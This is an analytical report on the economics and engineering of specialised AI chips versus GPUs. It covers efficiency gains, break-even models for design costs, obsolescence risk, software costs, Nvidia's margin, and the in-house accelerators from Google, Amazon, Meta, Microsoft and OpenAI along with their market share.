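In prefill, all of the prompt's tokens share one read of the weights. For a 2,000-token prompt on the same chip, the arithmetic takes about 61 milliseconds, while reading the weights still takes 9.5 milliseconds. The multipliers could therefore become over six times as fast before memory limited the speed, and a longer prompt would allow a larger gain.

Training also sends thousands of tokens through the same weights, then does roughly twice as much arithmetic to work out how each weight should change. This usually keeps the multipliers busy, but GPUs have already made most of the possible gains in multiplication, as Dally's table shows. Specialised chips can therefore improve on GPUs least in the phases where arithmetic matters most. Training also involves work that inference doesn't, such as storing intermediate results for the backward calculation and exchanging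 updates between thousands of chips.

### What gains remain

**Less programmability.** Dally's figures imply a gain of about 1.2 times from eliminating instruction overhead. Hameed and colleagues found that a gap of up to three times remained between their customised processors and an ASIC. Jouppi and colleagues cite a projection that the Convolution Engine, a programmable image processor, should come within a factor of two to three of hardware built for one routine. Both larger figures come from overlapping groups of Stanford researchers and concern images or video, which offer more opportunities for clever wiring than matrix multiplication does. A range of 1.2 to 3 times is reasonable, and the lower half seems more likely.

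Chips can perform more operations per second at lower precision. Microsoft's Maia 200 performs twice as many at 4 bits as at 8, according to Tom's Hardware, and Meta's MTIA 400 performs three times as many. But Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs already support 4-bit arithmetic, so a specialised chip would have to use fewer than 4 bits to gain an advantage over them from lower precision.

Accuracy makes that difficult. Nvidia's test chip ran BERT-Large on a reading-comprehension test where the model scored 90.9% at 32 bits. With ordinary 4-bit integers, its score fell by 89 percentage points. When the researchers gave each group of 64 numbers its own scaling factor, the score fell by only 0.8 points. Someone may find a similar fix for 2-bit formats, which could double efficiency again, but without one there is no gain over a current GPU.

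**On-chip memory.** Dally estimates that reading a 32-bit word takes 640 pJ from low-power DRAM, 50 pJ from a large on-chip memory and 5 pJ from a small memory beside the arithmetic units. On-chip memory can also be much faster. Under Dally's model, ten times the bandwidth would make decode about 3.6 to 9 times as fast.

The drawback is capacity. If a chip held 500 megabytes, a 70-gigabyte model would fill 140 of them, leaving no room for KV caches. That many chips could answer each user very quickly but still cost more per token than a GPU that serves hundreds of users at once. In prefill and training, GPUs already use each read of the weights for so many tokens that the gain is close to zero.

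**Built-in weights.** A model-specific chip never has to read its weights from memory. In the worked example, removing the 9.5 milliseconds spent reading weights, while keeping the same arithmetic speed, would make decode 300 times as fast for one user. It would be about ten times as fast with 30 users and about three times as fast with 100, but no faster with 300. The chip would still have to read each user's cache. If 30 users each had 10,000 tokens of text in Llama's format, reading their caches would take 6.7 milliseconds per step, and the gain would fall from ten times to 2.4. Multiplying by a fixed number also takes a simpler circuit than multiplying by any number, which could save some area and energy. None of these gains apply to training.

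**Networking.** Large models need many chips, which have to wait for one another's results. Google's PaLM training run reached 57.8% of its chips' peak speed, so eliminating every delay would have made it at most 1.7 times as fast. Not all of the lost time was due to the network. For current chips, Tom's Hardware reports estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that TPUs reach about 90% of their peak on transformers and GPUs 70–80%. By those figures, a GPU that also reached 90% would run 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast. Nvidia's network switches can already speed up communication between GPUs by adding up numbers in transit, which Dally says doubles the effective bandwidth for that step.

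| Source of gain | Plausible gain over a current GPU | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Less programmability | 1.2 to 3 times (energy for arithmetic) | Mainly prefill and training |
| Formats below 4 bits | 1 to 2 times | Mainly inference, if accuracy survives |
| On-chip memory | 3.6 to 9 times (speed) | Decode only |
| Built-in weights | 1 to 10 times with 30 to 300 users, up to 300 times with one (speed) | Decode of one fixed model |
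| Networking | 1.1 to 1.7 times (speed) | Training and models split across chips |

Multiplying these ranges together would exaggerate the total gain. On-chip memory and built-in weights, for instance, solve the same problem, so a chip that has one gains little from the other. For training, multiplying the upper ends of the three relevant ranges gives only about a tenfold gain, and a designer would have to achieve all three at once. A gain of two or three times is more believable, which is well short of the orders of magnitude Heim had in mind.

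Dally himself is more optimistic and says that efficiency can still improve by "several orders of magnitude", though the gains are getting harder to reach. His methods include lowering voltages, using numbers with fewer bits, moving data shorter distances and skipping calculations with zeros. Nearly all of these would work in a programmable chip, so they could make AI computing far cheaper without giving fixed-function chips much of an advantage. The exception is decode for a small number of users, where a GPU's multipliers are idle most of the time and a chip that avoids reading weights from DRAM could be ten or more times as fast.

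## When does a specialised AI chip pay for itself?

A chip that is two or three times as efficient as a GPU can still lose money. The buyer has to pay for the design before the first chip exists, and earns that money back only by doing a great deal of computing on the finished chips before GPUs catch up or the work changes. The decision was easy for Bitcoin because the efficiency gain was several hundredfold, but it isn't easy when the gain is only twofold.

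### A race with the general-purpose chip

Thompson and Spanuth built a simple model of the choice in 2018. A buyer can spend the same money on one specialised chip or on a series of general-purpose chips, each better than the one it replaces. The specialised chip is faster at the start but never improves. It is the better purchase if it has done more work by the time the series has cost as much as it did. That requires

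initial speed-up ≥ (e^(*rT*) − 1) ÷ (*rT*), where *r* = ln(1 + *λ*)

Here *λ* is the yearly improvement in the general-purpose chip's performance per dollar, and *T* is the number of years it takes the series to cost as much as the specialised chip:

*T* = (*m* ÷ 2) × (1 + *F* ÷ (*κN*))

In the model, the buyer replaces a general-purpose chip every *m* years. *F* is the fixed cost of the specialised design, *κ* is the cost of making one chip of either kind, and *N* is the number of specialised chips. Thompson and Spanuth had CPUs in mind and set *m* at four years, *F* at $30 million and *κ* at $50. The buyer pays $100 for a general-purpose chip, because the price also covers the maker's fixed costs, which are about as large as its manufacturing costs.

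Suppose a company makes a million specialised chips. The design adds $30 to each, for a total of $80, which would pay for 3.2 years of general-purpose chips. If those improve by 48% a year, they do on average twice as much work over the 3.2 years as the first one would have done, so the specialised chip has to start out twice as fast. With fewer chips, each carries more of the design cost and needs a bigger head start:

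| Initial speed-up | Chips needed at 48% yearly improvement (2000–2004) | Chips needed at 8% (2008–2013) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

The $30 million is for an older manufacturing process. Thompson and Spanuth put a leading-edge design at about $80 million in 2018, which would multiply every number in the table by 2.7.

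The last column is too optimistic for AI. At 81,000 chips, each chip costs about $420, and the formula assumes the buyer uses it for almost 17 years. If the buyer replaced it after four years, a twofold speed-up would require about 250,000 chips to pay for itself.

AI chips also improve faster than 8% a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the historical gain in cost-effectiveness at about 30% a year. At that rate, a specialised chip that costs as much as four years of GPUs must start out 1.8 times as fast as a GPU to pay for itself. If it costs as much as two years of GPUs, 1.3 times is enough.

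In the model, the specialised chip is designed only once. Xie and colleagues say this is often realistic, since the high design cost and long wait rule out a second attempt. Google has avoided this limit by designing seven generations of TPU in about ten years, but it pays for each new design.

### The two-for-two rule

A simpler test comes from research on "ASIC Clouds", data centres full of application-specific chips. *Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) states it as two conditions. First, running the computation on existing hardware must cost more per year than twice the new chip's non-recurring engineering cost (NRE). Second, the new chip must at least halve the total cost per unit of work, including hardware, electricity and the data centre. If both conditions are met, the project at least breaks even.

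In their example, a video company spends $30 million a year on converting uploads and could develop a chip for $10 million. If the chip halves the conversion cost, the company saves $15 million in the first year, which is $5 million more than it spent on development.

The rule is one case of a more general condition. A chip that makes each unit of work *s* times cheaper saves a fraction 1 − 1/*s* of whatever the buyer would have spent, so it pays for itself when

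spending × (1 − 1/*s*) > NRE

At *s* = 2, the buyer has to spend more than twice the NRE, as in the rule. A smaller gain raises this threshold sharply, to six times the NRE at *s* = 1.2.

### What a design costs

Most of the NRE in a small project can go on masks, the patterned plates used to print circuits onto silicon. Khazraee and colleagues collected prices for eight generations of manufacturing and found that a set of masks cost $65,000 at 250 nm and $5.7 million at 16 nm. The rest goes on engineers, design software, packaging and licences for ready-made circuits. For example, a chip that uses external memory needs a licensed memory interface, which cost nearly $900,000 at 16 nm.

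For a deep-learning chip, they estimated:

| | 40 nm | 28 nm | 16 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set of masks | $1.25 million | $2.25 million | $5.7 million |
| Total NRE | $3.3 million | $4.3 million | $8.6 million |
| Lifetime cost per unit of work (16 nm = 1) | 5.6 | 2.5 | 1 |

One study concluded that chip designers often choose too new a manufacturing process. A 40 nm chip was the cheapest option overall for anyone whose computing would otherwise cost between $3 million and $326 million. Even this old process made the work about 175 times cheaper than on a GPU, a saving of over 99%, so a newer process could save only a little more.

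This advice doesn't help anyone competing with GPUs today. The GPU in the comparison was Nvidia's K20X from 2012, which had no matrix units. If a specialised design is only two or three times as efficient as a current GPU, going from 16 nm back to 28 nm would cancel most or all of the gain, so the designer has to use roughly the same process as Nvidia and pay leading-edge prices.

Estimates of design costs vary widely because people include different things in them. For the same generation of manufacturing, Khazraee and colleagues estimate $8.6 million, while Thompson and Spanuth give $80 million. The lower estimate is for a small accelerator that a small team copies many times across the chip. Google's first TPU, a complete product from a large company, cost tens of millions of dollars, according to estimates that Thompson and Spanuth cite.

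A single manufacturing attempt costs much less than a whole programme. It requires one set of masks and some trial wafers, and if the chips are faulty, the company has to replace some or all of the masks and try again. Mask prices roughly doubled with each generation from 65 nm to 16 nm. If they kept doubling, a set would cost about $23 million at 5 nm, $45 million at 3 nm and $90 million at 2 nm. This is a crude projection, partly because newer printing machines need fewer masks for some layers.

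Estimates for a whole chip programme are several times higher. The consultancy International Business Strategies estimates about $540 million for a 5 nm chip, just under $600 million at 3 nm and $725 million at 2 nm. These figures are for large, complicated chips and include software, so a company that reuses circuits from an earlier chip could spend far less.

### A $500 million design

Suppose a leading-edge AI chip costs $500 million to develop. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 figure. The last column below shows how long OpenAI would take to spend enough on compute to break even if the chip could do all of OpenAI's work.

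| Gain in lifetime cost (*s*) | Spending needed to break even | Time for OpenAI to spend it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | $3 billion | 22 days |
| 1.5 times | $1.5 billion | 11 days |
| 2 times | $1 billion | 7 days |
| 3 times | $750 million | 5 days |
| 10 times | $556 million | 4 days |

No chip could take over all of OpenAI's work at once. But even if only a tenth of it moved to a chip with a twofold gain, the design would pay for itself in about ten weeks.

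A smaller user spending $50 million a year would take 20 years to spend the necessary $1 billion. Thompson and Spanuth give climate modelling as an example. Specialised hardware could in theory run more precise models, but there are few climate modellers and most use ordinary commercial chips. Cloud companies can help small users by designing one chip and renting it to thousands of them, as Google does with TPUs, provided the users all need the same kind of chip.

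The gain *s* must be measured in lifetime cost, which a more energy-efficient chip may reduce only slightly. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, estimates that in 2024 a data centre needed about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent (the computing power of one Nvidia H100 GPU). At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that comes to about $2,800 of electricity over four years, while most large buyers were paying over $36,000 for the hardware. A chip that used no electricity would therefore save only about 7% of the combined cost.

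Electricity costs matter much less for AI chips than for Bitcoin mining. An AI company with a limited power supply might still pay a lot for efficiency, since a chip that needs half the power lets it install twice as much computing in the same building. The benefit then comes from the extra computing rather than a lower electricity bill.

### Delay and obsolescence

For the largest buyers, design cost is a small part of the risk. Most of it comes from buying the chips, because a chip built for one model architecture loses its value when the company switches to another.

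A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a GPU lasts 48 months and loses value evenly over that time, because its owner can always give it other work or sell it. A specialised chip does the same work at 1/*s* of the price, but is worth nothing once the work changes. To beat the GPUs, it must stay useful for

48 months × (1/*s* + NRE ÷ price of the GPUs it replaces)

The first term in the brackets covers the hardware and the second covers the design. For *s* = 2 and a $500 million design, this gives:

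| Price of the GPUs replaced | Months to recover the hardware | Months to recover the design | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| $10 billion | 24 | 2.4 | 26.4 |
| $50 billion | 24 | 0.5 | 24.5 |

A buyer replacing $1 billion of GPUs would break even only if the specialised chips stayed useful for their whole life, so the design cost could easily stop the project. For a buyer replacing $50 billion of GPUs, removing the design cost entirely would shorten the time to break even by only two weeks.

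Designing and deploying an accelerator takes two to three years, and recovering its cost takes another 24 months, so the company must use much the same architecture for four to five years after the designers commit to it. A tenfold gain would cut the payback period to about five months, but the architecture would still have to last two and a half to three and a half years.

DeepSeek's models changed faster than that, so the hypothetical chip built around DeepSeek-V3 would have been obsolete before it arrived, however small its NRE. OpenAI or Google may keep their architectures for longer. A company that designs both its models and its chips can plan them together, while an outside chipmaker has to guess how the models will change.

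Delay is expensive even if the architecture stays the same, because GPUs keep improving. A sensible designer aims to beat the GPUs that will be on sale when the chip is due. But if the chip is a year late and GPUs become 30% more cost-effective in that year, a planned twofold gain shrinks to about 1.5-fold. The chip then has to stay useful for 31 months instead of 24 to recover the cost of the hardware.

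The assumption that GPUs keep their value until they wear out may seem generous, but recent prices support it. Epoch AI reports that the price of renting a GPU for an hour rose by about 30% in 2026. It also describes a deal in which xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, rented out its entire Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, a direct competitor. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for this data centre, which has the power of about 300,000 H100s, and part of another. If xAI had filled Colossus 1 with chips that could run only its own models, Anthropic would have had no use for them. (A glut of GPUs would lower their resale value and make specialised chips look less risky by comparison.)

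Programmable AI accelerators, such as TPUs, mostly avoid this problem because they can run next year's models too. They still have to keep up with GPUs, but their owners don't need to predict which kind of attention future models will use. A chip built for one architecture therefore has to offer a much larger gain than a TPU to justify the same investment.

### Software

A new chip also needs software. Thompson and Spanuth assume that a programmer writes five lines an hour, which at average American pay comes to about $11 a line. Rewriting a 100,000-line program would add $1 million to the fixed cost, and rewriting the 45 million lines of Microsoft Office about $500 million.

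An AI company has much less code to move than Microsoft does, and most of its models rely on a few heavily used routines. But counting lines understates the work, because those routines have to be extremely fast and engineers have to revise them whenever the models change. Khazraee and colleagues allowed six person-months for their deep-learning system's cloud software, but a company that wants its researchers to use a new chip every day needs a compiler, fast routines for each common operation, debugging tools, and people to maintain them. A team of 500 engineers at $400,000 each would cost $200 million a year. That is 0.4% of OpenAI's planned spending in 2026, but 40% of the budget of a company that spends $500 million.

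Bad software can also waste the hardware's advantage. Suppose a chip could in principle do twice as much work per dollar as a GPU, but its programs use the hardware only 60% as efficiently as GPU programs do. The chip then does only 1.2 times as much work per dollar, and the spending needed to recover a $500 million design cost rises from $1 billion to $3 billion. Nvidia has been improving CUDA, its system for programming GPUs, since the 2000s, and much of the world's AI code already runs on it.

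Some earlier specialised chips failed partly because programmers found them too hard to use. IBM, Sony and Toshiba developed the Cell processor, which went into the PlayStation 3 in 2006, and dropped the line three years later. But Thompson and Spanuth point out that the cost of rewriting code also discourages people from switching back to general-purpose chips. Google has already paid for most of its TPU software, so each new TPU faces a much lower barrier than a start-up's first chip.

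### Is the saving from specialisation or from Nvidia's margin?

So far, *s* has represented a better design. But a company that makes its own chips also stops paying Nvidia's profit margin, which can save a lot of money even if the chips are no better than GPUs.

Nvidia reported a gross margin of 75% for its financial year to January 2025. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after paying the direct costs of making the product, so a product that Nvidia sold for $100 cost it about $25 to make. A buyer who could get identical chips at cost would get four times as many for the same money. No buyer can do quite that well, because they would have to fund the chip design and software that Nvidia pays for out of its gross profit, and companies such as Broadcom charge for helping customers develop and produce their own chips.

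Dean's estimates for 2024 suggest how much Google, which makes its own chips, saves in practice. He divided each company's spending on AI servers by the computing power it gained:

| Company | Spending on AI servers, 2024 | Cost per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $22 billion | $22,000 |
| Meta | $20 billion | $36,000 |
| Amazon | $26 billion | $37,000 |
| xAI | $7 billion | $37,000 |
| Microsoft | $32 billion | $39,000 |

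Microsoft and xAI bought almost entirely from Nvidia. Amazon and Meta had their own chips, but at an earlier stage. Google got 1.6 to 1.8 times as much computing power for its money as the others, which Dean attributes to its TPUs.

Nvidia's margin could account for all of this saving, so it may not reflect any gain from specialisation. Google spends $15,000 less than a company paying $37,000. Even if only $20,000 of the $37,000 went to Nvidia and the rest paid for other equipment, Nvidia's gross profit on that sale would be $15,000. Google would therefore save the same amount even if a TPU cost as much to make as an equally powerful GPU. The estimates are also rough, because they rest on limited public information about purchases and compare chips by peak speed, which is a poor guide to how fast they run real models.

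An older comparison has the same problem. Xie and colleagues used 2018 cloud prices to calculate that training an image-recognition network on Google's TPU cost about half as much as on an Nvidia V100 rented from Amazon. But the TPU version reached the target accuracy after 64 passes through the training images, while the GPU version needed 84. That difference accounts for a factor of 1.3 in cost and may have had nothing to do with the chip. The remaining factor of about 1.5 includes any profits Google and Amazon made, which Xie and colleagues didn't know.

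On Dean's 2024 figures, making chips at Google's cost instead of paying $37,000 saves 41%. A $500 million design would therefore pay for itself once it replaced about $1.2 billion of purchases at Nvidia's prices, even if the chip had no technical advantage. Google's $22 billion of spending was far more than that. Large companies would have good reason to make programmable accelerators even if specialisation gained them nothing, so the growing number of in-house chips is weak evidence that they are much more efficient than GPUs.

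Savings from avoiding a supplier's margin are also less secure than savings from a better design. In April 2025, Dean projected that Google's cost would fall to $20,000 per H100-equivalent that year, while the others' would fall to between $22,000 and $23,000 as they bought newer hardware. That would reduce Google's saving from about 40% to about 11%, and the purchases needed to recover the cost of a $500 million design would rise to $4.5 billion. Nvidia could also cut its prices. At a 75% gross margin, it could charge 40% less and still keep 58% of its revenue after manufacturing costs. It has little reason to cut prices while it can sell every chip it makes, but a company that starts designing a chip today has to guess what Nvidia will charge in two or three years.

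## Which specialised AI chips are in use, and how specialised are they?

Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all have their own AI chips. All of these chips are programmable, so when a company changes its model, engineers rewrite the software and keep the chip. It is less clear how much the chips differ from GPUs, because Nvidia's GPUs now do the same matrix arithmetic in much the same way.

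A GPU still has many features that a neural network doesn't need. An Nvidia H100 has 132 processors, each able to hold up to 2,048 threads (separate strands of a program) and switch between them when one is waiting for data. It also has caches that automatically keep recently used data nearby, and circuits for the 64-bit arithmetic that scientists use. The in-house chips mostly drop these features and rely on the compiler to plan in advance when to move each block of data.

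### Google's TPUs

Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU, has two large cores for matrix multiplication and four SparseCores for table lookups. It does both training and inference, though Google launched it as a chip for "the age of inference" and Epoch AI's *Methodology* groups it with the training-focused TPUs.

Google announced the eighth generation of its TPU in 2026 as two chips, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. Google already had an inference-only TPU in 2020 and sold a small inference chip alongside a larger training chip in 2023, although NAND Research's *Google Cloud* (2026) calls the 2026 split the first. Neither of the new chips is limited to its main task. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that both "can run various workloads", and both support PyTorch and other software that developers already use.

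The two chips differ mainly in how they store and move data. Google connects 9,600 8t chips into one machine, with each chip linked directly to its neighbours in a three-dimensional grid. This works well for training, where much of the traffic follows a regular pattern. But a mixture-of-experts model may send a token to an expert on any chip, and a message crossing a large grid has to pass through many other chips. The 8i therefore uses a different network, Boardfly, which cuts the longest route by more than half. The 8i also has a separate circuit for combining results from many chips.

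The 8i has 384 megabytes of on-chip memory, three times as much as Ironwood. Vahdat says this keeps a model's "active working set" on the chip, but whether it does depends heavily on the model. Llama 3.3 70B uses 164 kilobytes of attention data per token, so 384 megabytes can hold the data for about 2,300 tokens. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's main cache uses only 890 bytes per token, so the same memory can hold about 430,000 tokens. Both models' weights are much too large to fit and stay in the 288 gigabytes of HBM beside the chip.

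Google claims that, compared with Ironwood, its previous chip, the 8i improves performance per dollar by 80% for serving models and the 8t improves it by about 2.7 times for training. Some of the gain probably comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia's GPUs already had. The heise online article *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* lists it as a feature of both chips.

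### Amazon, Meta and Microsoft

Amazon's Trainium chips both train and serve models. Each core has a matrix unit, separate circuits for simpler operations, and a group of small general-purpose processors. If researchers invent an operation that the other circuits can't handle, those processors can run it, though slowly.

Epoch AI estimates that Trainium2, the second generation, has about 66% of an H100's peak speed and costs Amazon about $4,000, compared with more than $20,000 for an H100. The third generation became generally available in December 2025 and has roughly twice the peak speed of Trainium2. Amazon advertises its new 144-chip server as 4.4 times as powerful as the old one, but more than half of that gain comes from having more chips.

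Meta designed its first MTIA chips for the recommendation models that choose posts and advertisements, and runs hundreds of thousands of them for inference on Facebook and Instagram. It now plans a new chip roughly every six months through 2027. This schedule makes each design less risky, because Meta can correct a wrong guess about future models in the next one. Tom's Hardware reports that Meta still relies on Nvidia for training its most advanced models and agreed in February 2026 to buy "millions of AI chips" from it.

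Microsoft misjudged its first AI chip, Maia 100, which was reportedly better suited to image processing than to generative AI and never ran AI services on a large scale. Its second chip, Maia 200, came about six months late, partly because OpenAI asked for design changes. It entered service in January 2026 and runs OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models, so it is an inference chip in practice. Microsoft says the chip delivers 30% more performance per dollar than the best hardware the company already had.

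Tesla spent years on Dojo, a training computer with its own chip, then disbanded the team in August 2025 and moved its effort to another chip line.

### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño in June 2026 and gave details at the Hot Chips conference in August. Broadcom helped develop the chip and has started shipping it, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. OpenAI says the design was ready for the factory in nine months, much less than the two to three years that Google's engineers allow for a whole accelerator project. (The longer figure also covers manufacturing and deployment.)

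Jalapeño is for inference only. It performs 3,400 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and almost four times as many at 4 bits, whereas most chips are only two or three times faster at 4 bits than at 8. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) points out that the chip's 4-bit format may not be good enough for training. The chip has 64 core slices, each with its own slice of memory. A core that reads from its own memory slice gets the data after a predictable delay, but the software has to put the right data there beforehand.

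Comparing these chips' arithmetic with their memory bandwidth shows most clearly how far they depart from GPUs. The last column below repeats an earlier calculation for 8-bit weights, ignoring attention data. It shows how many sequences a chip must process together before arithmetic, rather than memory bandwidth, limits its speed. A low number suits decode for few users, while a high number suits prefill and training.

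| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Sequences before arithmetic is the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2,000 | 3.35 | 300 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 5,000 | 8 | 310 |
| Google Ironwood | 4,614 | 7.37 | 310 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2,517 | 4.9 | 260 |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | 5,000 | 7 | 360 |
| Meta MTIA 400 | 6,000 | 9.2 | 330 |
| Meta MTIA 500 (due 2027) | 10,000 | 27.6 | 180 |
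| OpenAI Jalapeño | 3,400 | 15.4 | 110 |

The GPU bandwidths come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* and most of the other figures from Tom's Hardware. (It gives Meta's bandwidths in terabits, which must be a slip for terabytes.)

Google, Amazon and Microsoft have chosen almost the same balance as Nvidia, and so has Meta in the MTIA 400. They removed circuits they didn't need but still built chips for the same kind of work. Jalapeño is more specialised, since it reaches its arithmetic limit with about a third as many sequences as a Blackwell GPU. The difference is smaller at 4 bits, where Jalapeño needs about 220 sequences and Blackwell Ultra, Nvidia's upgraded version, needs about 470.

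Some of Jalapeño's lead in bandwidth comes from its HBM4 memory, which is a generation newer than Blackwell's. Nvidia's next GPU, Vera Rubin, also uses HBM4, and Nvidia rates its bandwidth at about 22 terabytes a second, more than Jalapeño's. OpenAI also compares a group of 128 Jalapeño chips with a rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs, which makes the gap in total bandwidth look much larger than the factor of 1.9 between individual chips.

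### Keeping the weights on the chip

Two smaller companies, Groq and Cerebras, have moved further from the GPU design by storing weights in on-chip memory during inference. Customers load the weights as software, so the chips can still run many models.

On-chip memory has far more bandwidth than HBM, partly because a chip can read from thousands of small memories at once. But each bit takes about six transistors, compared with one transistor and a capacitor in ordinary DRAM, so a chip can't hold much of it. Groq's chip has no HBM. Caballo Compute's *InferBench* lists it as having about 230 megabytes of on-chip memory and 80 terabytes a second of bandwidth.

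A model with 70 billion weights at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes, so it would fit on one Ironwood chip. It would need just over 300 of Groq's chips, not counting space for attention data. If those chips formed a pipeline, like the circuits in a Bitcoin miner, each would hold a piece of the model. Reading all the pieces one after another at 80 terabytes a second would take 0.9 milliseconds, compared with 9.5 milliseconds to read the model on Ironwood. The delay in passing results between chips reduces this advantage.

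The pipeline can serve many users at once, which spreads the cost of its 300 chips across them. But the owner needs enough users to keep it full, and a company with little traffic can't buy a tenth of it.

Cerebras avoids much of the traffic between chips by making each chip from a whole silicon wafer. By its own figures, the current version has 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory and 21,000 terabytes a second of bandwidth. The 70-gigabyte model needs two of these chips, which together use about as much silicon as 114 H100s, although the model would fit in the memory of one H100. Cerebras machines also have to stay busy to be worth using, because they, like those of SambaNova and Intel's Gaudi line, draw 10–60% more power when idle than Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs do.

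This trade-off can still make sense for customers who will pay for very fast answers. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025, so it evidently saw some value in the approach. (The deal was formally a licence, although Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) calls it an acquisition.) Nvidia has adopted specialised ideas before, such as matrix units.

### Which chips train the leading models

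Google trains Gemini on TPUs. Anthropic says it trains and runs Claude on TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia GPUs, though it hasn't published a split by model. Amazon had about 500,000 Trainium2 chips running for Anthropic at one site in Indiana by October 2025. According to Epoch AI, that site had become the largest AI data centre in the world in June, with the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. Anthropic has also ordered up to a million TPUs. City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* reports that Anthropic will get about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027.

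OpenAI "predominantly uses Nvidia chips", according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, but Microsoft serves some OpenAI models on Maia 200, and Amazon has agreed to supply OpenAI with two gigawatts of Trainium capacity. Meta, xAI and DeepSeek have trained their best-known models on Nvidia GPUs.

At least two leading developers train on programmable accelerators other than GPUs, and their models compete with the best trained on Nvidia's GPUs. So these accelerators are flexible enough for frontier research. None of these companies is known to have trained a leading model on a more specialised chip.

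### How much of the world's AI computing they supply

Published market shares range from under a fifth to over half, depending on what the analyst counts. Epoch AI has estimated sales for each type of chip by quarter, and its figures for July to September 2025 give three very different answers:

| What is counted | Share of chips that aren't GPUs |
|---|---|
| Number of chips | 53% |
| Peak 8-bit operations per second | 31% |
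| Money spent on chips | 17% |

The non-GPU chips are accelerators from Google, Amazon and Huawei (Ascend), which are also programmable. The calculation uses a lower number for Trainium2 than Epoch AI's original estimate of 2.5 million chips by the end of 2025, because Amazon later disclosed that it had 1.4 million. With the original estimate, the shares would be 58%, 34% and 19%.

Custom chips lead by number because each one tends to be less powerful. The v6e, the TPU that Google bought most that quarter, is slightly slower than an H100, while Nvidia's B300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. Custom chips' share of spending is lower still because Google paid about $4,100 for a v6e, while Nvidia's customers paid about $43,000 for a B300. Much of that difference is Nvidia's margin, so the share of spending understates how much computing Google gets.

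Operations per second is the most useful of these measures for a compute forecast, although Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls it an imperfect proxy. For example, it ignores memory bandwidth and so undervalues a chip like Jalapeño. By the same calculation, the share of non-GPU chips was about 30% in early 2024, fell to 23% by the end of that year as Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs arrived, and rose to 31% by mid-2025. Changes of a few percentage points mean little, because most of Epoch AI's estimates could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

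The share has probably grown since. Google and Amazon together supplied 27% of the computing power sold in the third quarter of 2025 and, by Epoch AI's estimate, 30% in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI found that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs doubled in the following quarter, to the equivalent of two million H100s. If Google's whole supply doubled while everyone else's grew by 25%, about the market's usual pace, Google's share would rise from 25% to about 35%. That may be too high, because Google has other manufacturing partners whose shipments may not have doubled.

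This is also the best available check on a projection, reported by Tom's Hardware in May 2026, that servers with custom chips would make up 27.8% of all AI servers shipped in 2026. The projection assumed that shipments would grow 44.6% for custom chips and 16.1% for GPUs, which implies a share of about 24% for custom chips in 2025. There won't be a final count until the year ends, but the growth in TPUs suggests that the share is rising, as projected, and that the projection may have been too low. The percentages aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's, though, because servers hold different numbers of chips.

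Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google holds about 25% of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, more than any other company, and that TPUs provide three quarters of that share. The TPUs Google holds therefore make up nearly a fifth of the total. The other large cloud companies rely mainly on Nvidia. Epoch AI leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's own chips because the two companies make so few.

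### Who has tested the claims

Most performance figures for these chips come from the companies that sell or use them, and the comparisons often favour the new chip. Google says that an Ironwood chip costs it 44% less over its lifetime than a GB200 server, a Blackwell system from Nvidia. But Google gets its TPUs without paying Nvidia's margin, so this figure doesn't measure how much better the design is. Hock Tan, chief executive of Broadcom, which makes money on every TPU, told investors that the TPU 8i "is comparable, if not surpasses" Vera Rubin, but didn't say on which task.

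OpenAI claims that Jalapeño beats Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 in performance per watt and in low-latency inference, where users need fast answers. OpenAI had working chips in its laboratory when it made the claim, which makes it more credible than one based on simulation. The chip's high bandwidth should also help with low-latency inference. But GB200 and GB300 are a generation older than Vera Rubin, and outsiders can't buy a Jalapeño to repeat the test. Outsiders can't test Maia and MTIA either, because those chips stay in their owners' data centres.

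MLPerf, a set of benchmarks run by an industry consortium, is meant to solve this. Its training tests measure how long each system takes to reach a target accuracy on a set task, so a company can't win by quoting a peak speed that its software never achieves. But participation is voluntary, and companies can skip the tests they expect to do badly on.

The most useful MLPerf comparison is a few years old. In a 2023 paper, Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues compared Google's TPU v4 with Nvidia's A100 in systems of similar size. The TPU was 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast, and the A100 used 1.3 to 1.9 times as much power. The researchers work for Google, but both companies had submitted their times under the same rules, and both chips were made with 7 nm technology. Multiplying the two ranges implies that the A100 used 1.6 to 3.2 times as much energy for the same training job. This agrees well with the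 two- to threefold gain that seemed plausible from the physics.

For inference, SemiAnalysis runs open-source software on Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs every day and combines the results with rental prices. The best platform depends on the size of the model, the length of the text and the number of users, so a single score would leave out a lot.

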